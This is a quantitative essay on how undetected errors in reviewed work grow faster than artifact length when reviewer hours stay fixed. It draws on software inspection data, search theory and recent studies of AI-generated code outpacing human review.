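# Modeling undetected errors as a function of artifact length under a fixed review budget

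## Errors, artifact length and reviewer hours

Reviewers read a finished piece of work to find errors before anyone relies on it. Editors review books, auditors review accounts, and software engineers review programs. Software engineers have kept unusually good counts of the errors they find since *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Michael Fagan, 1976) showed how to measure the results of a review.

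If an artifact gets longer and review hours stay the same, each line gets less attention and more errors go undetected. We can calculate how many more from a few quantities, but we need to define them carefully because engineers have counted lines, errors and hours in quite different ways.

### Lines and errors

An artifact is whatever the reviewers have to check, such as a program, a change to a program, a contract or a research report. Engineers use the word for much more than code. NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) lets teams inspect "any documented product", including plans and manuals.

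The length of the artifact, L, is a number of lines, and counting lines takes a convention even for code. Fagan counted executable instructions and declarations but not comments, so a thousand of his lines could fill well over a thousand lines of a printout. Kelly, Sherif and Hops, in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, counted pages instead. Only 16% of the 203 inspections they studied at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory dealt with code. Most of the others dealt with technical documents, for which nobody had a reliable line count. Their typical page held 38 lines, and a page with a diagram counted the same as a page of text.

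The choice of unit doesn't affect the result as long as everything else uses the same unit. A document of 1,000 lines with 0.02 errors per line has 20 errors. In the laboratory's pages, the same document has about 26 pages with 0.76 errors each, which again gives about 20. Someone who checks a report claim by claim could count claims and get the same total.

Length measures how much there is to check, but not how hard each line is. Fagan estimated that one statement in a detailed design became three to ten instructions of code, so a hundred lines of design give a reviewer far more to think about than a hundred lines of code. Comparisons between a short artifact and a long one make sense only when both are the same kind of work.

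Fagan defined an error as any condition that causes a malfunction or keeps the product from meeting its specification. NASA's term "defect" is broader and covers anything incomplete or incorrect relative to the requirements, the expectations for the software or the programming standards. This section can treat the two words as synonyms because the difference doesn't affect the arithmetic. The error count does depend heavily on which defects are included. Kelly and colleagues separated major defects, which would make the system fail in operation or miss a requirement, from minor ones, and they corrected grammar and spelling mistakes without recording them. Their average inspection found 4.2 major defects and 13.0 minor ones, so counting only the major ones would have given about a quarter of the total.

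Defect density, written δ (delta), is the average number of errors per line before review. It depends on the counting rule as much as on the author's skill, so two densities are comparable only if they were calculated with the same rule.

Code review has goals besides finding errors. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists sharing knowledge, knowing what teammates are doing and sharing ownership of the code. These may be worth the hours they take, but a count of undetected errors does not measure them.

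### Catching and missing

Suppose a document has 20 errors and a reviewer catches 12, or 60%. The reviewer misses the other eight, or 40%.

That describes one review on one day. Another equally skilled reader might have caught 9 errors, or 14. The *detection probability* is the chance that a reviewer working under given conditions catches any particular error. The *miss rate*, the chance that the reviewer misses it, is 1 minus the detection probability. An *expected number* is the average over many repetitions of the same situation. If the detection probability is 0.6 and there are 20 errors, the expected number caught is 12 and the expected number undetected is 8, though a single review may leave 5 or 11 undetected.

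Review speed is the condition that matters most here. The review budget H is the total number of reviewer hours available for the artifact, so one person working five hours and five people working one hour each both give a budget of five. If the reviewers divide the artifact so that each line is read once, the review speed v is the artifact's length divided by H, in lines per reviewer hour. In a meeting where four people go through the same text together for an hour, they use four reviewer hours but cover only one hour's worth of lines.

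The basic case uses round, made-up numbers: a budget of 5 reviewer hours, a density of 0.02 errors per line, and reviewers who catch half of the errors when they read 200 lines an hour. Reviewers who spend the full budget on a 1,000-line artifact read at exactly that speed. The artifact has 20 errors on average, so they can expect to catch 10 and miss 10. Catching 12 out of 20 would be a bit lucky but not remarkable, since if each error independently has a 50% chance of being caught, 12 or more are caught in about a quarter of reviews.

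The detection probability p(v) depends on the speed v, and U is the expected number of undetected errors. In the basic case, p(200) is 0.5 and U is 10.

This model already simplifies by counting every reviewer hour the same. Fagan noticed that most teams got worse at finding errors after about two hours and recovered after doing something else for a while, so he advised sessions of no more than two hours, at most twice a day. A team would therefore find fewer errors in five hours at one sitting than in five hours spread over a week. The model also simplifies by assuming that an error is gone once caught. In Fagan's procedure, someone had to verify each repair, and the team reinspected all the material if repairs touched more than 5% of it.

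### Linear and superlinear growth

A longer artifact has more errors, so we should expect more of them to get past review. The important question is whether the number of undetected errors grows in proportion to length or faster.

If a review of 1,000 lines leaves 4 errors and a review of 2,000 lines of the same kind of work leaves 8, the number of surviving errors grows linearly with length, and both documents have one error per 250 lines. If the longer document has 16 surviving errors instead, growth is *superlinear*, meaning faster than in proportion to length, and that document has one error per 125 lines.

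The growth exponent is the percentage by which undetected errors rise when length rises by 1%. An exponent of 1 means linear growth, and anything above 1 means superlinear growth. For larger increases, multiplying length by k multiplies undetected errors by k raised to the power of the exponent. If length doubles and undetected errors quadruple, the exponent is 2, because 2² = 4.

| Growth exponent | Undetected errors when length doubles | Undetected errors when length grows tenfold |
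|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 3.2 times as many |
| 1 (linear) | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | 32 times as many |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |

Two lengths and the errors left at each also determine the exponent, which is the logarithm of the ratio of errors divided by the logarithm of the ratio of lengths. In the example with 4 and 16 errors, the exponent is log 4 / log 2 = 2.

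The table holds only if the exponent is constant over the whole range, which it need not be. It may be 1.7 around a thousand lines and 1.1 around ten thousand. An exponent estimated from two distant points averages over everything between them, so it can hide the range where the exponent is highest.

### How review became something to measure

Programmers had little systematic review before the 1970s. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), programmers who got stuck asked a colleague for help and received spoken advice or notes in the margin of a printout. Fagan came to software at IBM in 1971 from hardware manufacturing, where design errors led to scrapped parts and visible costs. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalls finding no useful measurements in software. He spent three and a half years testing versions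 of a review procedure on real products, changing the number of inspectors or their roles and measuring the results.

In 1976 he published a procedure for formal inspection. A team of about four people, one of them a trained moderator, first studies the material individually. The team then meets, and a reader takes it through every piece of logic while the others look only for errors, without discussing solutions. The author makes the repairs afterwards, and the moderator checks that all of them were made. Later practice dropped much of this. Kamalı and colleagues describe an experiment by Lawrence Votta in which reviewers found most defects while reading alone, before any meeting. Code review today usually consists of one or two colleagues reading a proposed change on their own schedule. An hour of solitary reading is about the simplest kind of reviewer hour to count.

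Fagan also gave engineers a ratio to aim at, "error detection efficiency", which is the percentage of the errors in a product that an inspection finds. It is the detection probability expressed as a percentage. His best-known value for it comes from a 4,439-line application that two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna in 1975. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand lines. Testing found another 8 per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none, so the inspections found 38 of 46, or 82%.

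The weak point is the 46, because nobody knows how many errors a real program started with. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks* gives one substitute, the total number of errors that all the checks eventually found, which is in effect what Fagan used. Six quiet months are decent evidence that few serious errors were left at Aetna. But the total omits any errors that nobody had yet run into, and each of these would lower the percentage, so the published figure is best read as an upper limit. If another 10 per thousand lines had gone unnoticed, the inspections would have caught 38 out of 56, or 68%.

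Fagan's other figure is lower. In one systems-programming project, design and code inspections together found about two thirds of all errors reported during development. The same caution applies to that total, and Fagan warned that IBM's operating-system data did not represent every situation.

These two figures don't show how speed affects inspection, because neither measures what the same team would have caught in the same program with half the time. Aetna's inspectors went through their program four to six times as fast as Fagan's usual rate for systems programming and found a larger share of the errors. A more likely explanation than speed is that an insurance application is easier to inspect than the inside of an operating system.

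Fagan used detection efficiency to estimate how many errors remained after an inspection. He reasoned that if an inspection is 50% efficient and finds 10 errors in a module, about 10 remain. These are the numbers in the basic case above, and the reasoning is sound if the 50% is right. He was ranking modules by how error-prone they were, and he noted that the ranking holds if efficiency is fairly constant across inspections. Under a fixed budget, efficiency may not stay constant as the artifact grows.

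Few dispute that reviewers miss more defects when they spend less effort on an inspection. NASA's software engineering handbook warns that an inspection done with very little effort is very unlikely to have found most of the defects. Speed limits for reviewers are based on the same concern. For instance, *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) classes any review faster than 200 lines an hour as rushed.

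For a long time authors were slow enough that a team could more or less respect such limits. AI tools that write code have changed the balance between writing and review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one software company the number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold from early 2025 to April 2026, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. Individual changes seem to be getting longer too. In the survey by Newman and colleagues of developers at one large company, 60% of those asked said they had met overlarge changes more often since AI-assisted writing began, and 13% said less often, though these figures rely on recollection. For a reviewer with a fixed number of hours, it hardly matters whether the extra lines arrive as more changes or as longer ones, because they all draw on the same budget, so L can stand for the total number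 of lines.

If reviewer hours H stay fixed while artifact length L grows, there are more errors to find. Undetected errors would grow linearly with L if reviewers kept missing the same share of them. But reviewers also have to read faster, so they miss a larger share. How far above 1 does this raise the growth exponent, and at what lengths?

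## The basic equation and when it grows faster than length

Under a fixed budget, the expected number of undetected errors grows with length, with an exponent of 1 plus the speed sensitivity of the miss rate. Speed sensitivity is the percentage by which the miss rate rises when reviewers read 1% faster. The exponent follows from the factors that make up the expected number of undetected errors.

### The equation

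An artifact starts with δL errors on average, and reviewers who read it at L/H lines an hour miss a share 1 − p(L/H) of them. The expected number left is therefore

U = δL(1 − p(L/H))

In the basic case this gives 10, as before.

Length enters the equation twice, once through the number of errors and once through the reading speed.

The errors need not be equally easy to find. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, gives each defect its own probability of escaping, which depends on the effort that reviewers or testers spend. Because expected values add, the expected number of undetected errors is the sum of these probabilities, and 1 − p is their average.

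Engineers have used the parts of this equation for decades. Bell Labs researchers, in *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), related the effectiveness of several hundred code inspections to the effort spent per thousand lines, which is the inverse of reading speed (200 lines an hour is 5 hours per thousand lines). McCann, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, wrote *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?* (2004), which expresses missed defects as defect density times size times miss rate. In his linear fit, the miss rate rose by 0.075 percentage points for each extra line per hour of preparation. Reviewers who prepared at 200 lines an hour would miss 15% of the defects that were eventually found.

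McCann concluded that costs grow linearly with the size of the code, because he let the review hours grow too. His teams prepare at the speed that minimizes the total cost of inspection and testing, which is about 91 lines an hour with his figures and doesn't depend on size. At his density of 0.04 defects per line, they would miss 2.7 defects in 1,000 lines and 5.5 in 2,000.

If the same teams instead have only five preparation hours, they miss 15% of 40 defects in 1,000 lines, which is 6, and 30% of 80 defects in 2,000 lines, which is 24. Doubling the length quadruples the misses. The detection curve is the same, so the faster growth comes entirely from fixing the hours.

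### The growth exponent

The calculation works for any smooth detection curve. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln U = ln δ + ln L + ln(1 − p(L/H))

Suppose L rises by 1% while δ and H stay the same. The term ln L adds 1% to U. Reading speed also rises by 1%, so the last term adds whatever percentage the miss rate gains from reading 1% faster. That percentage is the speed sensitivity

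s(v) = −v p′(v) / (1 − p(v))

where p′(v) is the slope of the detection curve at speed v. The slope is negative when detection falls with speed, so the minus sign makes s positive. The growth exponent is the sum of the two effects, 1 + s(v).

Undetected errors therefore grow faster than length wherever detection is still falling with speed, and in proportion to length wherever the curve is flat. A high miss rate alone doesn't make them grow faster than length. If reviewers miss 90% of errors at every speed, undetected errors grow linearly, but if they miss only 1% and that rate doubles when they read twice as fast, undetected errors grow with the square of length. McCann's straight line makes the miss rate proportional to speed, so s is 1 and the exponent is 2 until the miss rate reaches 100% at about 1,330 lines an hour. He warned that a curve would fit better than a line near either end.

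Detection can also stay constant at first and then fall. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, models institutions such as patent offices and courts, where review works properly as long as incoming work takes no more hours than reviewers have. Beyond that point, some submissions go unreviewed or reviewers check each one less thoroughly, and detection falls. In the terms used here, undetected errors grow linearly up to reviewers' capacity and superlinearly just after it. Naito calls the capacity constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, so the model supports the form of the argument but does not estimate where detection starts to fall.

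### The running example

The basic case gives only one point on the detection curve, half the errors caught at 200 lines an hour. To calculate U at other lengths, we need a whole curve, and a simple one through that point is

p(v) = 1 − 2^(−200/v)

At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer spends 18 seconds on each line. On this curve, each 18 seconds per line halves the number of errors still undetected, so a reviewer who spends 36 seconds misses a quarter of all errors. This is the exponential law that Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes from Koopman's work on search theory in the 1940s. It is often written p(v) = 1 − exp(−v0/v), where p(v) is the fraction of errors caught at v lines an hour and v0 is the speed at which reviewers catch about 63% of them, here 139 lines an hour.

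With 5 reviewer hours and 0.02 errors per line, the curve gives these results:

| Lines (L) | Lines per hour | Errors present | Errors found | Undetected errors (U) | U compared with row above | Growth exponent at this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 4 times | 1.69 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 40 | 11.7 | 28.3 | 2.8 times | 1.35 |
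| 4,000 | 800 | 80 | 12.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 times | 1.17 |
| 8,000 | 1,600 | 160 | 13.3 | 146.7 | 2.2 times | 1.09 |

For this curve, s(v) is v0/v, so the growth exponent is 1 + 693/L, or 1.69 at 1,000 lines. To check this by hand, suppose the reviewer reads 1% faster, at 202 lines an hour instead of 200. The miss rate rises from 50% to 50.34%, a relative increase of 0.69%, so the exponent is 1 + 0.69.

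The exponent is highest for short artifacts, which have the fewest undetected errors. Going from 250 lines to 500 multiplies undetected errors by eight but adds only about two, while going from 4,000 to 8,000 multiplies them by 2.2 and adds 79. A high exponent means that undetected errors will multiply quickly if the document gets longer, but someone deciding whether to rely on the document should look at U itself.

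The number of errors found is nearly constant over the lower half of the table, and on this curve it cannot exceed 13.9 at any artifact length. Reviewers find fewer errors per line as they speed up but cover more lines, and the two effects almost cancel. Russell's inspection counts, reported in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), look similar. Inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour and in 0.8% at 750, which is about six errors an hour at either speed.

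Managers who track only the errors found in review can overlook a large increase in undetected errors. In the running example, a team that moved from 2,000 lines to 8,000 would report 13 errors instead of 12, while the number it missed would rise from 28 to 147. Naito makes the related point that institutions respond to the errors they detect and do not see the rest.

### Why faster growth cannot last

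Reviewers cannot miss more errors than the artifact contains. The detection probability is never below zero, so the miss rate is never above 1, and

U ≤ δL

The bound still holds if some repairs introduce new errors. McCann cites an estimate by Capers Jones that about 8% of fixes do. Each repair then removes one error and adds about 0.08 on average, so the total still falls.

The bound limits how far U can exceed proportional growth. If reviewers miss half the errors in a 1,000-line artifact, their miss rate can at most double, so U for a longer artifact can be at most twice what proportional growth would give. At 8,000 lines, proportional growth from 10 undetected errors gives 80, the running example gives 146.7, and the bound is 160. If reviewers miss only 10% of errors in the short artifact, U could reach ten times the proportional figure.

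An exponent above 1 can therefore stay constant only over a limited range of lengths. If the miss rate starts at 50%, U reaches its bound, the total number of errors, after one doubling of length with an exponent of 2 and after two doublings with an exponent of 1.5. Extrapolating an exponent of 2 from such short artifacts to ones ten times as long would predict more undetected errors than the total number of errors.

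With constant density, superlinear growth can only be a transition between two linear regimes. If reviewers with unlimited time would catch only 90% of errors, they miss about 10% in very short artifacts, so U is about 0.1δL. In very long artifacts they catch almost none, so U is close to δL. U grows faster than length only in between, as it rises from the first line to the second.

The running example has no such ceiling on detection, so review of very short artifacts is nearly perfect. Reviewers who spend five hours on 100 lines leave 0.002 errors. When the artifact is very long, the same five hours give each line hardly any review, and the exponent approaches 1 but never reaches it.

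### The chance of an error-free result

One undetected error may invalidate a mathematical proof or make a dosage table dangerous, so a reader may care more about the chance of having no undetected errors than about their average number.

Suppose that errors fall independently along the text, each line having the same small chance of containing one, and that reviewers catch each error independently with probability p. A line then contains an undetected error with probability δ(1 − p), and the chance that none of the L lines does is (1 − δ(1 − p)) multiplied by itself L times. When the probability per line is small, this is very nearly

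exp(−U)

The number of undetected errors follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent rare events.

At 0.02 errors per line, nobody should expect a clean result. The chance is 73% at 250 lines, 8% at 500 and about 1 in 22,000 at 1,000. Most of those errors may be harmless, though. If one error in twenty is serious, and serious errors are as hard to spot as the rest, the density of serious errors is 0.001 per line and the chances are easier to compare:

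| Lines | Expected undetected serious errors | Chance of none, independent errors | Chance of none, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.13 | 88% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 61% | 67% |
| 2,000 | 1.41 | 24% | 41% |
| 4,000 | 3.36 | 3.5% | 23% |
| 8,000 | 7.34 | 0.07% | 12% |

U quadruples between 500 and 1,000 lines, so the chance of a clean result is raised to the fourth power and falls from 88% to 61%. If the miss rate were constant, doubling the length would only square that chance.

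The last column uses a formula from chip manufacturing, where engineers met the same problem in the 1960s. If faults were independent, almost no large chip would have worked, but far more did. *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture* (Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev) explains that faults cluster in some regions of a silicon wafer. If the fault density varies randomly, following a gamma distribution, the chance that a chip has no faults is (1 + λ/a)^(−a), where λ is the average number of faults and a smaller a means stronger clustering. In one of the paper's calculations, for chips with about 6.7 faults on average, 0.12% are fault-free if faults are independent and 49% if they cluster strongly.

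The same formula works for undetected errors, with U in place of λ, as long as reviewers still catch each error independently. The table sets a to 1. Clustering doesn't change the average number of errors, so U stays the same, but it concentrates the errors in fewer artifacts. More artifacts are therefore clean, and the rest have more errors on average. At 4,000 lines, an artifact that isn't clean has an average of 4.4 undetected serious errors with clustering and 3.5 without.

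How reassuring this is depends on the size of the clusters. The last column is for artifacts that are good or bad throughout, as when a careless author wrote the whole thing. If density instead varies independently between 500-line stretches, a 4,000-line artifact has eight chances to include a bad stretch. Its chance of a clean result is then 6%, much closer to the 3.5% for independent errors than to the 23% in the table.

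Software errors do seem to cluster. In *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025), more than 80% of modules had no known faults. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) examined a library of numerical routines after three decades of heavy use and found every known defect in 20% of the components. Neither figure proves much by itself, because most modules would be empty by chance if there were fewer faults than modules, and larger modules tend to collect more faults. Bug counts for whole projects also vary widely. Those in *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) had a mean of 501 and a variance of 15 million, while a Poisson distribution with that mean would have a variance of 501. Some of the difference must come from project size. All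 three papers suggest clustering, but they don't supply a value of the parameter *a* for a document under review.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute a well-known calculation about AI-written text that resembles the Poisson result. In that calculation, a language model that gets each token (a word or part of a word) wrong independently 1% of the time produces an entirely correct 100-token answer only 37% of the time. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens are critical, and that after a mistake on one of these the model keeps writing fluently but builds on the mistake, so errors cluster. Their argument is plausible, but they built it from other people's results and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their formula together on one benchmark.

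Reviewers' misses can cluster too. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs written by another AI and could look up any of nine figures at a stated cost. In 96% of the 120 reviews in which it knew the true error rate, it looked up either all nine figures or none. Each brief had at most one error, so the experiment could not show several errors escaping together, but a reviewer who works this way would catch all the errors in a brief or miss them all.

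That pattern can change the risk far more than it changes the average. Suppose reviewers of a 1,000-line artifact with 20 errors catch every error half the time and none the other half. U is still 10, as in the basic case, but the chance of an error-free result rises from 1 in 22,000 to 50%.

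## How detection falls with reading speed

The running example used an exponential detection curve mainly for simplicity. Other curves also have reviewers catching half the errors at 200 lines an hour, but they slope differently at that point. The growth exponent is 1 plus the speed sensitivity of the miss rate, so it changes with the slope.

Each curve comes from an assumption about how reviewers spend their time, which is easier to see in seconds per line than in lines per hour. A reviewer who reads v lines an hour spends 3,600/v seconds on each line, or 18 seconds at 200 lines an hour. Suppose that the time needed to find an error varies from error to error. The miss rate is then the share of errors that take longer to find than the reviewer spends on their line.

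Speed sensitivity, s, is the time spent per line multiplied by the rate at which the reviewer is still finding the remaining errors when they move on. This is because a reviewer who reads 1% faster spends 1% less time on each line and misses the errors they would have found in that time. If they are finding 2% of the remaining errors per second after 18 seconds, s is 0.36 and the exponent is 1.36. Undetected errors grow fastest with length when reviewers have to leave each line while they are still making good progress on it.

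### A miss rate proportional to speed

McCann fitted a straight line to inspection results at Lockheed Martin, p(v) = 1 − mv, with m = 0.00075. The miss rate is mv, and v is L/H, so

U = δL × mL/H = δmL²/H

With the running example's hours and density, doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 lines quadruples U from 3 to 12, because s is 1. This curve keeps McCann's slope, so it starts from a 15% miss rate at 200 lines an hour rather than 50%.

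McCann's fit gives a miss rate of 2.7 divided by the number of seconds spent on each line. Under this fit, reviewers find nothing in the first 2.7 seconds, and after that each doubling of the time halves the number of errors left. The exponential curve predicts fewer misses at very slow speeds, because each extra 18 seconds halves the number left. If McCann's fit held however slowly people read, the average time needed to find an error would be infinite, since a few errors would take extremely long to find. He offers it as a fit to data and does not claim that reading works this way.

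The data are also thinner than the formula suggests. McCann could not publish the project's own figures, so he used simulated ones with the same characteristics. The standard error of the slope is only about 5% of its value, but he tests the slope against a critical value of 2.3646, which belongs to seven degrees of freedom, so the regression probably used only eight or nine points. The line reaches zero detection at about 1,333 lines an hour, more than four times his teams' average of about 300.

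The line gives an odd result at high reading speeds. With five hours of review, it predicts that the number of errors found rises to 33 at about 3,300 lines, then falls to zero at 6,667 lines. Reviewers could find 33 errors in the 6,667-line artifact by reading only half of it. No sensible reviewer would do worse by trying to read everything, so actual detection must depart from the line before it reaches zero.

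McCann's line also has a problem at slow speeds. It assumes that very slow reading finds every counted error, but McCann, like Fagan, counts only the errors that someone eventually discovered. If one error in ten stays hidden through review, testing and use, the true miss rate at 200 lines an hour is 23.5%, of which only 13.5 percentage points vary with speed. This lowers s from 1 to 0.57 and the growth exponent from 2 to 1.57. The quadratic growth therefore depends on the assumption that very slow reading misses almost nothing.

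### Random search

The exponential curve comes from the search for objects at sea. In the 1940s, B. O. Koopman derived the probability of finding an object after a given amount of searching, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains his derivation for rescue planners. The derivation assumes that the object lies still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the search area. It also assumes that the searcher's path wanders so that parts of it that are not too close together are positioned independently of each other, and that the searcher always sees the object within a fixed distance of the path and never beyond it.

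The derivation needs one quantity, *coverage*, which is the area that the searcher sweeps divided by the area to be searched. Call it C and cut the path into n equal pieces. Each piece sweeps a fraction C/n of the area, so it misses the object with probability 1 − C/n. The pieces are independent, so the probability of missing the object on every piece is

(1 − C/n)ⁿ

For a coverage of 1, the probability of missing an error is 34.9% with 10 pieces and 36.6% with 100. It approaches e⁻¹, or 36.8%, as the pieces get smaller. For any coverage c, the limit is e⁻ᶜ, so the detection probability approaches 1 − e⁻ᶜ.

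In a review, the search area is the text and the reviewer's attention does the sweeping. A reviewer who spends twice as long on each line sweeps twice as much, so coverage is inversely proportional to speed. If v0 is the speed at which coverage is exactly 1, then C = v0/v and

p(v) = 1 − exp(−v0/v)

At v0, the total amount of text reviewers read, counting repeats, equals the length of the artifact. They still miss 37% of the errors because they read some of the text twice and some not at all. In the running example, v0 corresponds to 26 seconds per line.

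The same law follows if a reviewer finds any given error at a constant rate, however long they have already looked. *Comparison of Innovative Strategies for the Coverage Problem* (2025), a paper on underwater robots, derives it by dividing the search into tiny time steps, in each of which the searcher may miss the target. Lijo writes the law with a constant κ, the mean time to find a defect present in an AI-written draft. For the running example, κ would be 7.2 hours at 1,000 lines and 14.4 hours at 2,000, because the reviewer has twice as much text to search.

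A constant rate of discovery makes s proportional to the time spent per line, which is why s was v0/v in the running example. It is above 1 for reviewers who read more slowly than v0 and below 1 for those who read faster. The number of undetected errors is

U = δL × exp(−v0H/L)

For long artifacts this is close to δL − δv0H, and the second term, δv0H, is the running example's limit of 13.9 errors found.

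Reviewers don't read at random, and the Coast Guard treats the random-search law as a lower bound for an organized search. Its upper bound comes from a searcher who follows parallel tracks and never overlooks anything within range, so the detection probability equals the coverage until both reach 100%. In the running example, coverage at 200 lines an hour is 0.69, so a perfectly organized reader with the same sweep would find 69% of errors, compared with 50% under the random-search law.

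However, an orderly searcher who often overlooks things comes close to the random result. The Coast Guard calculates the chance of detection when each look at a place has only some chance of success and the searcher uses the spare effort to look again. At a coverage of 1, the searcher finds the object 75% of the time if each look has a 50% chance of success and 68% if each look has a 25% chance, compared with 63% for random search. This is a better reason to use the curve for reviewers, who read in order but may look at a wrong line several times before they notice the error. The calculation requires each look to be independent, but a reviewer who has misunderstood a function will probably misunderstand it again on the second reading.

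Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, found a flaw in Koopman's derivation. Koopman cuts the path into ever smaller pieces and treats them all as independent, but a searcher who moves continuously is always close to where they were a moment ago. Shubert modelled the path as a random walk along a line. The chance of detection then rises at first with the square root of time, because the searcher keeps crossing the same ground. The mean time to find the object grows roughly with the square of the region's length, whereas in Koopman's model it grows in proportion to the length. A reviewer who drifted through a document like this would need about four times as many hours for a document twice as long. The objection probably matters less for reading than for ships, because most reviewers start at the top and work down, and they can jump to another page at will.

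Search theorists did not regard the exponential law as universal either. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called it fairly realistic in many military applications but said it had definite drawbacks in others.

### Errors that more reading does not reveal

More reading time probably won't expose errors that depend on something outside the text, although the exponential curve implies that enough time removes every error. A reviewer can read a dosage table all week without learning that the clinic changed its scales. The Coast Guard separates *detecting* an object from *recognizing* it as the thing being sought. Similarly, a reviewer may read a line and have no way of knowing that it is wrong.

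McCann finds the same limit in testing. Testers who have to accept the requirements as given cannot find errors in them, and he leaves those defects out when he calculates how effective the tests are.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people reviewing AI drafts that can appear to work at handoff but later fail in deployment, an audit or a legal check. In their model, the probability that a draft still has an undetected error falls exponentially with review time, down to a floor. They assume that each further hour of review helps less than the one before and that review alone may be unable to remove some errors.

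Dividing their formula by the probability of an error before review turns it into a detection curve with a ceiling c:

p(v) = c(1 − exp(−v0/v))

Suppose the ceiling, the largest share of errors that reviewers would catch with unlimited time, is 70%. For reviewers to still catch half of all errors at 200 lines an hour, v0 must rise from 139 to 251 lines an hour, meaning they must find the detectable errors faster.

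The speed sensitivity s is v0/v multiplied by the share of missed errors that reviewers could have found with more time. At 200 lines an hour, v0/v is 1.25 and reviewers miss 50% of all errors. Undetectable errors make up 30 of these 50 percentage points, and errors that reviewers could have found with more time make up the other 20. The share is therefore 20/50 = 0.4, and s is 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5.

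As artifacts get longer, U moves from the line 0.3δL towards the line δL, and it grows faster than in proportion to length only between the two. The exponent is 1.08 at 250 lines, peaks at 1.51 near 820 lines and falls back to 1.10 at 8,000. The height of the peak depends on the detection ceiling. If the ceiling were 90% and reviewers still caught half the errors at 200 lines an hour, the exponent would peak at 2.10, at about 390 lines.

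With a 70% ceiling, 6 of the 20 errors in a 1,000-line artifact remain undetected however long reviewers read. Bartolucci and Vivo chose this form because it was reasonable and did not estimate the floor from observations. Some practitioners doubt that a floor exists. McCann cites a claim by Ron Radice, who wrote a book on software inspections, that inspections with 100% effectiveness are becoming more common. But on McCann's measure, an inspection can score 100% and still leave errors that nobody has noticed.

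### Easy and hard errors

Readers notice some errors quickly, such as a misspelled variable, but find others only through a long chain of reasoning. Wagner gives each type of defect its own distribution of detection difficulty. He warns that a single effectiveness figure for a whole technique is a coarse approximation, because it doesn't show how much the difficulty varies.

Suppose that each error follows the exponential law but has its own speed constant x, high for easy errors and low for hard ones. A reviewer at speed v misses that error with probability exp(−x/v). The overall miss rate is the average of these probabilities over all the errors, so it depends on how x varies. If x itself has an exponential distribution with mean μ, the average has a simple form:

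miss rate = ∫ (1/μ) exp(−x/μ) exp(−x/v) dx = v/(v + μ)

The integral runs over all positive x. Setting μ to 200 gives a miss rate of 50% at 200 lines an hour, and the detection curve is

p(v) = 1/(1 + v/200)

The only change from the basic exponential case is that the speed constant now varies between errors. Its median is 139, the value every error had before, so the typical error is no harder to detect.

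Reviewers find the easy errors first, and the remaining ones are harder on average, so the rate of discovery falls as they keep looking. They find 5.6% of the remaining errors per second at first, but only 2.8% per second after 18 seconds on a line. If all errors were equally hard to find, the rate would stay at 3.9%. Compared with that case, reviewers miss fewer errors when they read fast and more when they read slowly. At 400 lines an hour they miss 67% instead of 71%, but at 50 lines an hour they miss 20% instead of 6%.

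The formulas are

U = δL²/(L + 200H) and s(v) = 200/(200 + v)

The sensitivity is always below 1, so the exponent is below 2. It is close to 2 for very short artifacts, 1.5 at 1,000 lines and 1.2 at 4,000 lines. U approaches 0.02L − 20 for very long artifacts.

Mixed difficulty could also explain why McCann found a straight line. When v is small compared with μ, the miss rate v/(v + μ) is nearly v/μ, which is proportional to speed. With μ = 1,333, reviewers would miss 13% of errors at 200 lines an hour, compared with 15% on his line. The two stay fairly close at his teams' speeds, though detection never falls to zero on the mixed-difficulty curve. They would be hard to distinguish with eight or nine data points.

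The model uses an exponential distribution for x because it makes the integral easy. Other distributions give other curves. If 30% of errors have a speed constant of zero and the rest share the same nonzero constant, the average is exactly the curve with a 70% ceiling. An undetectable error is therefore the extreme case of a hard one, with a speed constant of zero.

### Careful reading until time runs out

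Some reviewers read at a fixed speed and stop when their time runs out, leaving the rest unread. Suppose they read 200 lines an hour and catch half the errors in those lines. In five hours, they read 1,000 lines.

Up to 1,000 lines they read everything and miss half the errors, so U = δL/2, or one error for every 100 lines. Beyond 1,000 lines they still find 10 errors and miss all the others:

U = δL − 10

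Each additional 100 lines now adds two undetected errors, twice as many as before. The graph of U is two straight lines with a kink where the review time runs out, as in Naito's model of institutions that reach their capacity. Beyond the kink, the miss rate averaged over the read and unread parts is 1 − 100/v, where v = L/H, so s = 100/(v − 100). The exponent is 1 up to 1,000 lines, jumps to 2 just past that length, and falls to 1.33 at 2,000 lines and 1.14 at 4,000.

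The jump exaggerates how suddenly review gets worse. At 1,100 lines, U is 12, compared with 11 if reviewers had been able to keep the same speed. If reviewers ran out of time at different lengths, the average curve would bend gradually.

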